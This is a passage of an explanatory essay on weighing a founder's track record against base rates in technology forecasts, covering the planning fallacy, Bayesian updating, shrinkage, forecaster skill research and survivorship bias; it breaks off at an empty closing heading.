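# When a founder's track record should outweigh base rates in technology forecasts

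## Base rates, track records and the question being asked

Technology forecasting means estimating whether a new product or capability will exist, and by when. Two kinds of relevant evidence often conflict. Similar past projects frequently ran late or failed, but the founder making the promise may have already done something most people thought impossible.

Suppose a founder built a payments company that millions of people use. She now runs a start-up developing a household robot, and she announces that it will ship in twelve months. Her announcement is a dated claim, a public statement that a specified thing will happen by a stated time. An investor has to decide how much her success in payments should count as evidence that the robot will ship on time.

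The alternative to trusting her is to look at everybody else. A base rate is how often something happens across a group of comparable past cases. If one in ten hardware start-ups that promised a product within a year delivered it within the year, the base rate is 10 percent, and those start-ups are the reference class, the group from which the forecaster takes the rate. (Which start-ups count as comparable is open to argument, since she belongs to many groups at once.)

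### The curriculum project

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he came to see the difference between these two ways of forecasting. In the 1970s he convinced officials at Israel's education ministry that high schools needed a course in judgement and decision-making, and he formed a team to write it. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long the team would need to give the ministry a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

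One member of the team, Seymour Fox, was a dean of education who knew how other curriculum projects had gone. Kahneman asked him to think of teams that had started from scratch and to picture them at the same stage. Fox said about 40 percent had never finished, and he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman then asked how their own team compared, and Fox rated it slightly below average.

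Fox himself had written down an estimate of about two years. He knew the history but had not connected it with his own forecast. The team talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. It finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later called the team's first approach the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as the number of chapters left and the pace so far. The outside view is forecasting from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman treats the outside view as an anchor, which the forecaster then adjusts for the details of the case. To guess the height of an unknown woman in New York, one starts with the average for women in the city, then guesses higher after learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball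 team. The payments company is the same kind of information as the son's position on the team, relevant but only useful with an average to adjust.

The project took eight years, which was within Fox's range, but Kahneman calls that match a fluke and does not offer it as proof of the method. Fox's survey relied on his memory of a handful of projects. The safer lesson is that informed people, including a specialist, can know the relevant history and still fail to use it in their forecasts.

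### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department, named the general pattern the planning fallacy: people underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when many of their earlier ones have run over. They traced it to the inside view. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, so the planner leaves it out. But if there are ten independent possible mishaps, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Adding some slack rarely solves the problem, because people start from the original date and adjust too little.

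Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect on 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. The students predicted, on average, that they would need 33.9 more days. They took 55.5. Only 29.7 percent met their own best estimate. When the researchers asked for a date on the assumption that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, the average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students met even that. (The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so they understate the overrun.)

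Still, students who predicted later dates did finish later, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. Even a badly optimistic date can therefore help to rank one project against another. If the founder predicts twelve months and another founder predicts five years, the first will probably finish sooner, even if neither finishes on time.

Buehler and his co-authors also distinguished between two kinds of history that a forecaster could use: other people's experience and the person's own. The founder's earlier launches belong to the second kind, which people tend to make poor use of. Students in these experiments blamed their past delays on temporary, outside causes that they saw as irrelevant to the next task. When the researchers had them connect their past experience to their prediction, the optimistic bias disappeared. Observers overestimated how long other people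 would take, so a sceptic who doubles every founder's timeline may be too pessimistic.

### Building things and forecasting them

A founder's track record can mean her past results in building or in forecasting, and people often confuse the two. A founder who set out to make a payments company and made one has a record of building. A record of forecasting is a list of dated, checkable predictions with their outcomes. She may not have one, or she may have a bad one if the payments company launched two years after the date she first gave.

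The usual test of a forecasting record is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen.

Most people do poorly on this test. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies in which people gave a range that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range about 2 percent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. Weather forecasters were an exception, and their ranges for the next day's temperature contained the true value about as often as they claimed. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to meteorologists facing the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly finding out whether they were right. Someone who launches a new kind of product every five or ten years gets very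 little of that practice, however good she is at launching.

There is some direct evidence that people who do something well may not forecast it well. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, described asking people how simulated runs of the strategy game Civilization V would have gone if something had happened differently. Some people who knew a great deal about the game forecast poorly, while others who knew much less but applied simple statistical rules did reasonably well. This surprised the interviewer, since winning seems to require foresight, and Tetlock said he had assumed more or less the same. The interviewer suggested that good players might have a feel for the best move but no trained intuition about moves they would never consider. The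 research was still in progress, and Tetlock was tentative about it. Still, the analogy with a founder is fairly close, because she can make good decisions for years without knowing how long the whole effort will take.

Expertise raises a similar problem. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The project called the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers superforecasters. Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes one of them, Marc Koehler, a former US diplomat who had worked on China for many years. He did badly on the China questions and better on the African ones, though he had never worked on Africa, and it took deliberate effort to catch up on China. This is only one case, and Hickman notes that Tetlock's earlier research, which found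 that experts forecast poorly, did not compare them directly with superforecasters.

A forecaster's past accuracy does help predict their later accuracy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that across all forecasters one year's accuracy correlated at 0.65 with the next year's. But these forecasters had answered an average of 121 questions over two years, while a founder who has publicly named one date has a record of only one forecast.

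### Whether and when

"It will ship in twelve months" combines two predictions, that the robot will ship and that it will do so on time. These can have very different odds, as they did in the curriculum story. About 60 percent of the teams Fox remembered finished, so the textbook had a slightly better than even chance of being completed. But none of those teams had finished in less than seven years, so it had almost no chance of being done in two.

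The wording of the question matters too. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman retold the story and stressed that one has to define exactly what one is asking. He had asked when the team would hand a completed textbook to the ministry. In a founder's forecast, "ship" might mean putting ten robots in the homes of friendly testers or ten thousand on sale to anyone, and the founder can be right about when one will happen and wrong by years about the other.

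The chance that the robot ships on time is the chance that it ships at all, multiplied by the chance that it is on time if it ships. People who claim that a founder's record should override the base rate might mean only that it should move the estimate somewhat. They might instead be making a much stronger claim about one of these two chances, that the usual failure rate does not apply to her or that the usual delays do not. Suppose, for illustration, that half of comparable projects ever ship, and that a fifth of those ship by the promised date.

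| What the forecaster does with her record | Ships at all | On time, if it ships | Ships within twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Moves both estimates somewhat | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Replaces the base rate for whether | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Replaces the base rate for when | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Replaces both | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The case for a celebrated founder is usually a case about whether. She can raise money, hire good people and keep going where others give up. A forecaster who accepts all of that, and nothing more, goes from 10 percent to 18. Even certainty that the robot will ship some day would only bring the figure to 20. To get past even odds on the date, the forecaster needs a reason to believe the schedule, and success in payments is not obviously one. (How large a move her record has earned is a matter of arithmetic, which depends on how well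 one success separates skill from luck.)

The "when" column is hard to estimate for a product with no close relatives. Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the unit of comparison. Development projects in different technologies may have little in common in total cost, but their percentage overruns are easier to compare because the causes of unrealistic planning are much the same everywhere. Similarly, a forecaster who cannot say how long household robots take to develop can still ask how long other projects took relative to the time promised. The textbook took eight years, against a promised time of about two.

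### Starting from the base rate, and leaving it

Superforecasters usually consult the outside view first. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, the book Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner, about whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. A superforecaster would find out what share of American households own pets, about 62 percent, before considering what they know about the Renzettis.

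There is decent evidence that using base rates helps. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour and included base rates. The trained group's accuracy scores were 6 to 11 percent better than the control group's in each of four years. Forecasters also tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive link to accuracy. Kokotajlo reasonably worries that questions with a good comparison class may simply be easier. The tags were also self-reports. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, avoided relying on self-reports by training a text classifier to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations, and found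 that the top forecasters used them more.

Most of these questions were about geopolitics and closed within about a year. A superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed thought that predicting the appearance of new technologies was very difficult, so applying the findings to a forecast about a robot takes some judgement.

Uniqueness is a matter of degree, Tetlock and Gardner write in a passage that Farnam Street quotes, so a founder's admirers may be wrong to say that no average applies to her. Superforecasters looked for comparison classes even for the hunt for the fugitive warlord Joseph Kony. Tetlock, who has often heard political events called unique, collected hundreds of events that smart people had described that way and checked the forecasts. The best forecasters turned out to be pretty well calibrated on them. Karvetski and colleagues concede that insight into the mind of an unusual decision-maker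 will sometimes beat a crude class of dissimilar cases, but they expect the outside view to do better more often over many questions.

In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, professional forecaster Ryan Beck says the key question is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. His example is US inflation after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Inflation had exceeded 5 percent in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, and forecasters who relied on those figures, including Beck, missed the surge. He still advises keeping the base rate when in doubt, because it reflects causes of failure that nobody would think to list.

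For events with no precedent, the superforecaster Robert de Neufville recommends reasoning forward from causes to effects. A pedestrian who sees a car coming, for example, doesn't need accident statistics. He warns that this reasoning quickly becomes unreliable as the chain of causes gets longer, and he would still compare the event with more routine ones and stay highly uncertain. By these standards, the founder's fame is a weak reason to depart from the base rate for when a technology will arrive. A working prototype and a factory already making parts would be much better reasons, because few steps remain and an outsider can inspect them.

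Kahneman and Tversky accepted the complaint that a forecaster who stays near the average will almost never predict an exceptional success. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few of the exceptions only by wrongly labelling many other cases as exceptional, and that this is usually not worth doing. A venture investor might accept those errors anyway, because rare large wins pay for many losses, but a hospital deciding whether to budget for the robots next year has much less reason to.

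## Weighing one person's record against a base rate

A forecaster can use a short calculation with a few inputs to estimate how much a founder's success in payments should change a forecast about a household robot. The founder's admirers and sceptics disagree mostly about how much founders differ in skill, which is one of those inputs.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 20 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

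new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose 20 percent of comparable ventures succeed, and the evidence is the founder's earlier success. The forecaster needs to know how common an earlier success is among founders whose next venture succeeds and among those whose next venture fails. If the figures were 30 percent and 15 percent, the ratio would be 2. Doubling the original odds of 1 to 4 would give 2 to 4, a probability of 33 percent.

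An impressive fact about a founder is evidence of success only if it is more common among founders who succeed than among those who fail. The ratio for confidence is close to 1, because nearly every founder who announces a bold date is confident, including those who will miss it. Moving far from a low base rate takes a large ratio: going from 20 percent to 50 percent takes a ratio of 4, and going to 80 percent takes 16. Anyone who gives the robot an 80 percent chance because of the founder's past is therefore claiming that such a past is 16 times as common among founders who succeed as among those who fail.

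The likelihood ratios for a founder's separate successes can be multiplied only if the successes are independent given the hypothesis. Three hit products from one company during one boom are therefore weaker evidence than three hits in different companies and decades. A hit launched in 1996 should also get a lower likelihood ratio than the same hit from 2003, because ordinary founders had more hits in 1996. *The State of American Entrepreneurship* (Guzman and Stern, 2016) used business registrations from 32 US states and counted a start-up as a growth success if it went public or sold for a significant sum within six years. It found that the 1996 cohort was the most successful in US history relative to the size of the economy. The chance that a start-up of a given initial quality would succeed fell sharply in the late 1990s and had not recovered by 2008.

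### Shrinkage

Shrinkage means pulling an individual's observed result towards the group average, more strongly when the record is short or noisy. For a record of successes and failures, a simple formula does this:

estimate = (base rate × k + successes) / (k + attempts)

The number k acts as a count of imaginary earlier attempts in which the founder succeeded at the base rate. With a base rate of 20 percent and k = 10, she starts with two successes in ten imaginary attempts. One real success brings the total to three in eleven.

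| Record | Calculation | Estimated chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| 1 success in 1 | (2 + 1) / (10 + 1) | 27% |
| 3 successes in 3 | (2 + 3) / (10 + 3) | 38% |
| 5 successes in 5 | (2 + 5) / (10 + 5) | 47% |

The estimate in the last row looks low. An average founder would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of five successes in a row, yet the formula gives a founder who has done it slightly less than an even chance of a sixth.

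Whether that is too harsh depends on k, the variance due to luck in a single attempt divided by the variance in true success rates between people. When people differ little in skill, k is large, and even a good record is mostly luck. With a 20 percent base rate, a k of 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points between founders, and roughly four in five founders would have a true rate between 6 and 37 percent. If the standard deviation were only 4 points, k would be about 100, and five straight successes would raise the estimate to just 24 percent. If it were 23 points, k would be 2, and the estimate would rise to 47 percent after one success and 77 percent after five in a row.

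Actuaries developed this formula, part of what they call credibility theory, early in the twentieth century, when they had to decide how far an employer's own accident record should change its insurance premium. The larger the employer and the longer its record, the more its premium depends on that record rather than on the industry rate.

The best-known demonstration is Efron and Morris (1975), *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, which predicted how 18 major league players would hit for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 at bats. Using each player's early average as the prediction gave a total squared error of 17.56. Shrinking every average towards the group average cut the error to 5.01 and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. The shrinkage kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from the group average, which corresponds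 to a k of roughly 170 at bats in the formula above. Major league hitters are all very good, so most of the difference between their averages after a few weeks is luck.

Roberto Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage did worse. He had started by hitting .400, and the method predicted .290, but he hit .346. Efron and Morris had included him to test the method on an extreme case, because they knew from other seasons that he was exceptional. They also tried a modified rule that limits how far an estimate can move from the player's own results. One version predicted .351 for Clemente. But it did worse than full shrinkage on Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and went on to hit .316, because it kept his estimate closer to his start. Over all 18 players, a mild limit predicted better than full shrinkage, while a stronger limit predicted worse.

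A rule that exempts extreme records from shrinkage applies to flukes as well as real stars. The good reason to exempt Clemente was his performance in earlier seasons, which the 45 at bats did not include. A forecaster who wants to exempt a founder likewise needs evidence from outside the record being shrunk. The size of her one success does not count, because it is already part of that record.

### When a few people are far better than the rest

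The formula assumes that skill varies smoothly, with most people near the middle. A founder's admirers usually believe instead that nearly everyone is ordinary and a handful of people are far more skilled. Suppose that 1 percent of founders succeed 80 percent of the time and the rest succeed 20 percent of the time.

Before any evidence, the odds that a given founder is exceptional are 1 to 99. An exceptional founder succeeds 80 percent of the time and an ordinary one 20 percent, so by the odds form of Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds by 4. After three successes the odds are 64 to 99, a 39 percent chance that she is exceptional. The forecast for her next venture is the average of the two success rates, weighted by these probabilities: 0.393 × 80% + 0.607 × 20%, or about 44 percent.

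| Record | Odds that she is exceptional | Chance that she is exceptional | Chance of success next time | Same record with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 1 to 99 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 success in 1 | 4 to 99 | 4% | 22% | 27% |
| 3 successes in 3 | 64 to 99 | 39% | 44% | 38% |
| 5 successes in 5 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% | 75% | 47% |

If exceptional founders are rare and the rest are ordinary, one success should barely change the forecast, even less than under the smooth assumption. The founder is far more likely to be an ordinary person who got lucky than one of the rare exceptions. By the fifth success, luck is the less plausible explanation, and the record should outweigh the base rate. People who believe in rare geniuses should therefore require several successes before calling someone a genius, though they often treat one as proof.

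Founders differ less overall in this second world, where the standard deviation of their true success rates is about 6 points, against 12 in the first. A forecaster who knew only that figure would set k to about 45. The shrinkage formula would then give 22 percent after one success, which is right, and 29 percent after five, which is far too low. The standard deviation is enough for judging a first success, but to judge a long winning streak, the forecaster also has to know whether a small group of founders has much higher success rates than everyone else.

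These results depend heavily on guesses that nobody can make precisely. If exceptional founders were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, five straight successes would give about 50 percent instead of 75. A failure divides the odds by 4, so four successes and one failure count the same as three successes and no failures. The calculation therefore needs the whole record, including failures, which is hard to get for someone who became known by succeeding. The calculation also assumes that whatever made her good at payments makes her good at robots.

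### How unequal people are, and how much of it shows in advance

O'Boyle and Aguinis's *The Best and the Rest* (2012) examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that individual performance did not follow the bell curve that personnel research had long assumed. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* reviewed evidence from many fields and found that the top 1 percent of people produced from 4 percent to over 80 percent of total output. In less complex jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, they produced 3 to 3.7 percent. Start-ups are near the high end of this range. Among companies funded by the accelerator Y Combinator, the top 0.5 percent account for more than two-thirds of total market value.

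These gaps seem to favour the admirers, but they are differences in outcomes, and the formulas require differences in skill. Daniel and Todd give the example of bestselling authors, the top 1 percent of whom stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median. One reader guessed in reply that such an author is only a little more talented, with a slightly better marketing team, in a market where small advantages snowball. Daniel and Todd agreed that talent need not explain the gap. Small advantages also snowball for payments companies, since each new user makes the service more useful to the others. A founder whose company is worth a hundred times as much as its nearest rival has still had only one success in one attempt.

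A forecast depends on how much of the difference between people is visible beforehand. The best evidence in Daniel and Todd's review comes from science. Past citations predict later citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. Their best guess is that large predictable differences are widespread in complex work whose results can scale up, but they call this debatable and say the investigation left them a little less confident than before.

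Another reader cited a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Many inventors with poor ratings go ahead anyway, so the ratings can be checked against results. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55 percent succeeded commercially, while none of those with the lowest did. Another reply noted that the raters could pick out the top 2 percent but could hardly distinguish among inventions ranked between 2 and 20 percent. Because the programme rated inventions rather than inventors, it is better evidence for inspecting the robot itself than for relying on its founder's record.

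Guzman and Stern likewise found signals of a start-up's prospects at or near registration, such as its legal form, its name and whether it protects its ideas. They stress that these are signs of ambition and quality, not causes, so registering in Delaware does not make a company grow. A forecaster who adjusts a base rate for a founder's record risks counting the same advantage twice. An experienced founder tends to set up her next company the way promising companies do, so a base rate drawn from companies set up that way already includes some of her advantage.

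None of this determines k for founders. The cleanest way to estimate it is to follow people who have started more than one company and measure how much better the previously successful ones do than the others.

### What ten dated claims can show

The same problem is worse for forecasting records, which are usually shorter and harder to score. If a founder has made ten dated claims and seven came true, the usual 95 percent interval for the founder's true hit rate runs from roughly 35 percent to 93 percent, which includes both poor and superb forecasters. Someone with a true rate of 35 percent would get seven or more right a little under 3 percent of the time, and someone with a true rate of 93 percent would get seven or fewer right about as often. With 70 hits in 100 claims, the interval would narrow to about 60 to 79 percent, but a founder who makes two dated claims a year would need 50 years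 to make 100.

Shrinkage helps here as well. If one claim in five of this kind normally comes true and k is 10, seven hits in ten give an estimate of 45 percent. That is well above the base rate and well below the 70 percent that her supporters would quote. (It also matters whether the seven were hard. Promising next month's minor update on time is a hit too.)

A count of hits ignores how sure the forecaster was. Tournaments use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Even with this measure, the effect of luck shrinks slowly as forecasts accumulate. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025), a mathematician at the University of York, calculated how slowly by comparing a hypothetical perfect forecaster with one who is always 10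 points off.

Suppose every question is a coin toss. The perfect forecaster says 50 percent and scores 0.25 each time. The other says 60 percent and scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it does not, for an average of 0.26. The difference in skill is 0.01 per question, while luck moves the second forecaster's score by 0.10 in either direction. The typical effect of luck on the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions it is 0.01, equal to the difference in skill, and the worse forecaster still has a 16 percent chance of coming out ahead. After 400 questions the chance is 2 percent. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) gives nearly the same figure, about 15 percent, for tournaments of 100 questions.

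In 2010 MacKay won his department's World Cup forecasting contest, which covered 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. His rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is at least about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. The runner-up had just submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds.

A better scoring method would not remove the difficulty. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, a 2021 paper on forecasting contests, proves that any contest that reliably picks a near-best forecaster needs a number of events that grows with the inverse square of the accuracy gap it is meant to detect. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many events. The number also rises slowly with the number of forecasters.

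### What identifies good forecasters

Tournaments with many questions identify skilled forecasters, and *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) tested which signs of skill predict accuracy. The study took 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project, split each person's questions randomly into two halves, and checked how well measures from one half predicted accuracy on questions outside that half. It reported the results as correlations, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none.

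| Known about the forecaster | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness of forecasts to the crowd's consensus | 0.60 |
| Revising in small steps | 0.45 |
| Revising often | 0.32 |
| Score on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Score on political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0.00 |

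Past accuracy is the first thing to weigh, and the correlation between a person's accuracy on two sets of questions shows how far to shrink their record toward the average. Someone whose accuracy was one standard deviation better than average on half the questions is expected to be 0.74 standard deviations better on the other half. From one nine-month season to the next, the correlation fell to about 0.45, so an old record deserves more shrinkage than a recent one. Kokotajlo's figure for the same project was higher, at 0.65, but the samples and measures differ. Profits were a worse guide. In the project's prediction markets, rankings by earnings correlated at only 0.25 and 0.18 between seasons, against 0.37 and 0.44 for rankings by Brier score. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a founder's fortune as a forecasting record.

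The spread of skill probably also explains why a few dozen questions produced a correlation of 0.74, when 100 questions barely separated two people in the coin-toss example. An open tournament includes both careful and careless forecasters, and a short record is enough to distinguish many of them, but ranking two good forecasters takes a much longer one.

People who called themselves experts on one set of questions very consistently did so on the other, but they were no more accurate on either. Atanasov and Himmelstein also collected earlier results relevant to well-known founders. In Tetlock's study of political experts, those who were more famous, advising governments and appearing in the media more often, tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. In a study of clinical trials, doctors who had worked on a trial were slightly worse than outside observers at predicting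 whether the treatment would work, though the difference was not statistically significant. A founder forecasting her own product is in much the same position as those doctors.

A bold date scores badly on the second line of the table because it is far from the consensus by design, and usually that should count against it. But Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that closeness to the consensus is a poor way to find people whose unusual views are right, and those are the founders an investor most wants to find. A founder's habit of revising may be more useful. A founder who adjusts her date by a few weeks whenever news comes in is behaving like the accurate forecasters in the project, unlike one who holds to a date for two years and then moves it by three years.

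When a founder has no long record, a test can partly substitute for one. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour exam that explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. The top 20 percent of test-takers forecast about as well as superforecasters, although a third of the superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile. The exam is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, according to a post of the same name in the newsletter Telling the Future. An investor could use it to catch a founder with poor judgement about probabilities, but should be more cautious about treating a high score as a reason to believe the date she predicts.

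Even a good forecasting record has limits when the subject is new technology. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions to resolve from a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Over all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters, despite their records,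 had no edge over people who knew the subject.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and their views on risks out to 2100 were all close to zero. Skill at forecasting the next few years therefore gave little guidance about whose long-range view to trust. If a founder has reliably predicted her product releases, that is some reason to trust her date for the next one, but much less reason to trust a date she gives for something twenty years away.

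## How selection makes luck look like skill

If 10,000 equally skilled founders each had a 20 percent chance of success in any one venture, about 2,000 would succeed with their first company. If those 2,000 all started another, about 400 would succeed again, and if those 400 tried a third time, about 80 would have succeeded three times in a row. Only luck would separate these 80 from the rest, but each would look exceptionally talented, and the public would mostly hear about them and not the other 9,920.

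If each venture has a 1 in 5 chance of success, a founder picked in advance has a 1 in 125 chance of succeeding three times in a row by luck alone, so such a streak would suggest skill. But forecasters usually consider a founder only after her successes have made her famous. Among 10,000 founders, about 80 should succeed three times in a row by luck, and about three should succeed five times in a row.

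Even when some founders are exceptional, others still succeed repeatedly by luck. Of 10,000 founders in the previous section's mixed population, where 1 in 100 is exceptional, about 51 exceptional founders and 79 ordinary ones would succeed three times in a row.

A single success is far more common. If 10,000 equally good founders each made three attempts, regardless of how the earlier ones turned out, about 4,900 would have at least one success. The payments founder may be one of these. Her admirers know about the payments company but may never have heard of two earlier companies that closed within a year.

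### The failures that drop out of sight

Survivorship bias is the error of judging from successes alone because the failures are no longer visible. Managers learn by watching other companies, but they can only watch the ones that still exist, and books and the business press favour the most successful of those. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed that a risky practice can therefore appear to improve performance when it has no effect on average performance.

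Suppose 100 companies spread their money over several products and 100 others bet everything on one. Every cautious company earns a 5 percent return. Half of the bold ones earn 35 percent, and the other half lose 25 percent and close. The average return is 5 percent in both groups. But an observer who studies the companies later finds 100 cautious ones earning 5 percent and 50 bold ones earning 35 percent, and concludes that boldness raises returns by 30 percentage points.

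Marina Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, describes how Denrell came to the idea. At a seminar on people who had started several companies, the speaker argued that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support from sceptics. Denrell thought founders would also need these qualities "to fail spectacularly". A founder who gives up early, or who can't persuade anyone to invest, loses very little. The payments founder's persistence and persuasiveness are therefore weaker evidence for the robot than business biographies would suggest.

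Denrell thinks missing data is only about half of the problem. Even when people know as much about a failed company as about a successful one, they describe the same behaviour differently, calling a gamble visionary if it succeeded and reckless if it failed. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) explains that writers also select among the successes, picking the few that have whatever feature the story is about. A writer who believes that great founders set impossible deadlines can easily find several who did.

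### Correct extreme predictions

Survivorship bias hides people who failed. People can make a similar error when judging forecasters whose failures are all on record, if they look only at the moments when something dramatic happened.

Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. In their model, a forecaster who weighs all the available information seldom predicts extreme events, because they are rare. A forecaster who overreacts to weak evidence predicts them often, and so is right about more of them.

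Suppose that 5 of every 100 new products become huge hits, and that customers are excited early on about three of the hits and 19 of the other 95 products. Of these 22 products, only three, about 14 percent, become hits, so a careful forecaster never predicts one. She is wrong 5 times in 100. An excitable forecaster predicts a hit every time customers get excited. He misses two hits and raises 19 false alarms, so he is wrong 21 times in 100, but he correctly predicts three hits. A magazine looking for someone who predicted a huge hit will interview him, even though her forecasts were more accurate.

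Denrell and Fang ran two laboratory experiments and found, consistent with the model, that people whose wild predictions came true were, on average, the worst predictors. They then studied several years of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with the Harvard Business Review, Denrell (2013) reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed the actual outcomes by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others.

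Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final period of the data, when he was one of the few to predict high inflation. He credited a visit to a jeans maker in California that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before that, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A blogger at Daily Speculations criticises the study for using only three years of data, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and for treating a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20 percent above or below the average prediction. The share of unusual outcomes that a forecaster called correctly had a correlation of 0.53 with the size of their average error, which the blogger thinks would happen by chance anyway.

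The complaint about the data is fair, since three years is a short period and the 41.5 percent figure describes one person. The complaint about the measure is less convincing, because the built-in link is more or less what Denrell and Fang were trying to demonstrate. Anyone who often forecasts far from the consensus will have more spectacular hits and more large errors. Atanasov and Himmelstein's study of the Good Judgment Project also supports Denrell and Fang, because closeness to the consensus was one of the best signs of accuracy.

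The paper claims that a correct extreme prediction *may* indicate poor ability, but Denrell went further in the interview, saying that successful bold predictions are no evidence of competence and that even two are probably a fluke. That is too strong as a general rule, because a forecaster with much better information would also make bold predictions. Suppose a third person can spot all five hits with only five false alarms. She has more correct extreme predictions than the excitable forecaster, and she deserves her reputation.

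All of their bold predictions together are enough to tell these two apart, since half of hers come true and only 14 percent of his do. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) argue more generally in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that forecasts can safely be grouped by what the forecaster said, but that grouping them by what happened is misleading. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

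A simulation shows how misleading selection can be. One forecaster used the best available information properly. Another had the same information but deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast, on a scale where outcomes typically fall about 1 away from the average.

| | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Proper forecaster | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Deliberate exaggerator | 2.51 | 1.16 |

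The exaggerator was about four times worse overall, yet came out ahead on the very occasions that people remember.

Elaine Garzarelli, a well-known Wall Street example, warned of a crash shortly before Black Monday in 1987 and was for a while the Street's best-paid strategist. She later ran a series of mutual funds that did poorly, according to a Wall Street Journal column excerpted in The Dangerous Economist's *"Experts" who correctly predicted big stock market changes once ...* (2025). Such cases illustrate the problem but don't prove it, because a columnist can pick out forecasters who later failed as easily as a biographer can pick out winners.

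The equivalent exercise for a founder is to collect every bold claim she has made with a date attached, including those about products she quietly cancelled, and see what fraction came true. A list of the times she was right and everyone else was wrong is not a substitute.

### When the biggest winners are less able than the next tier

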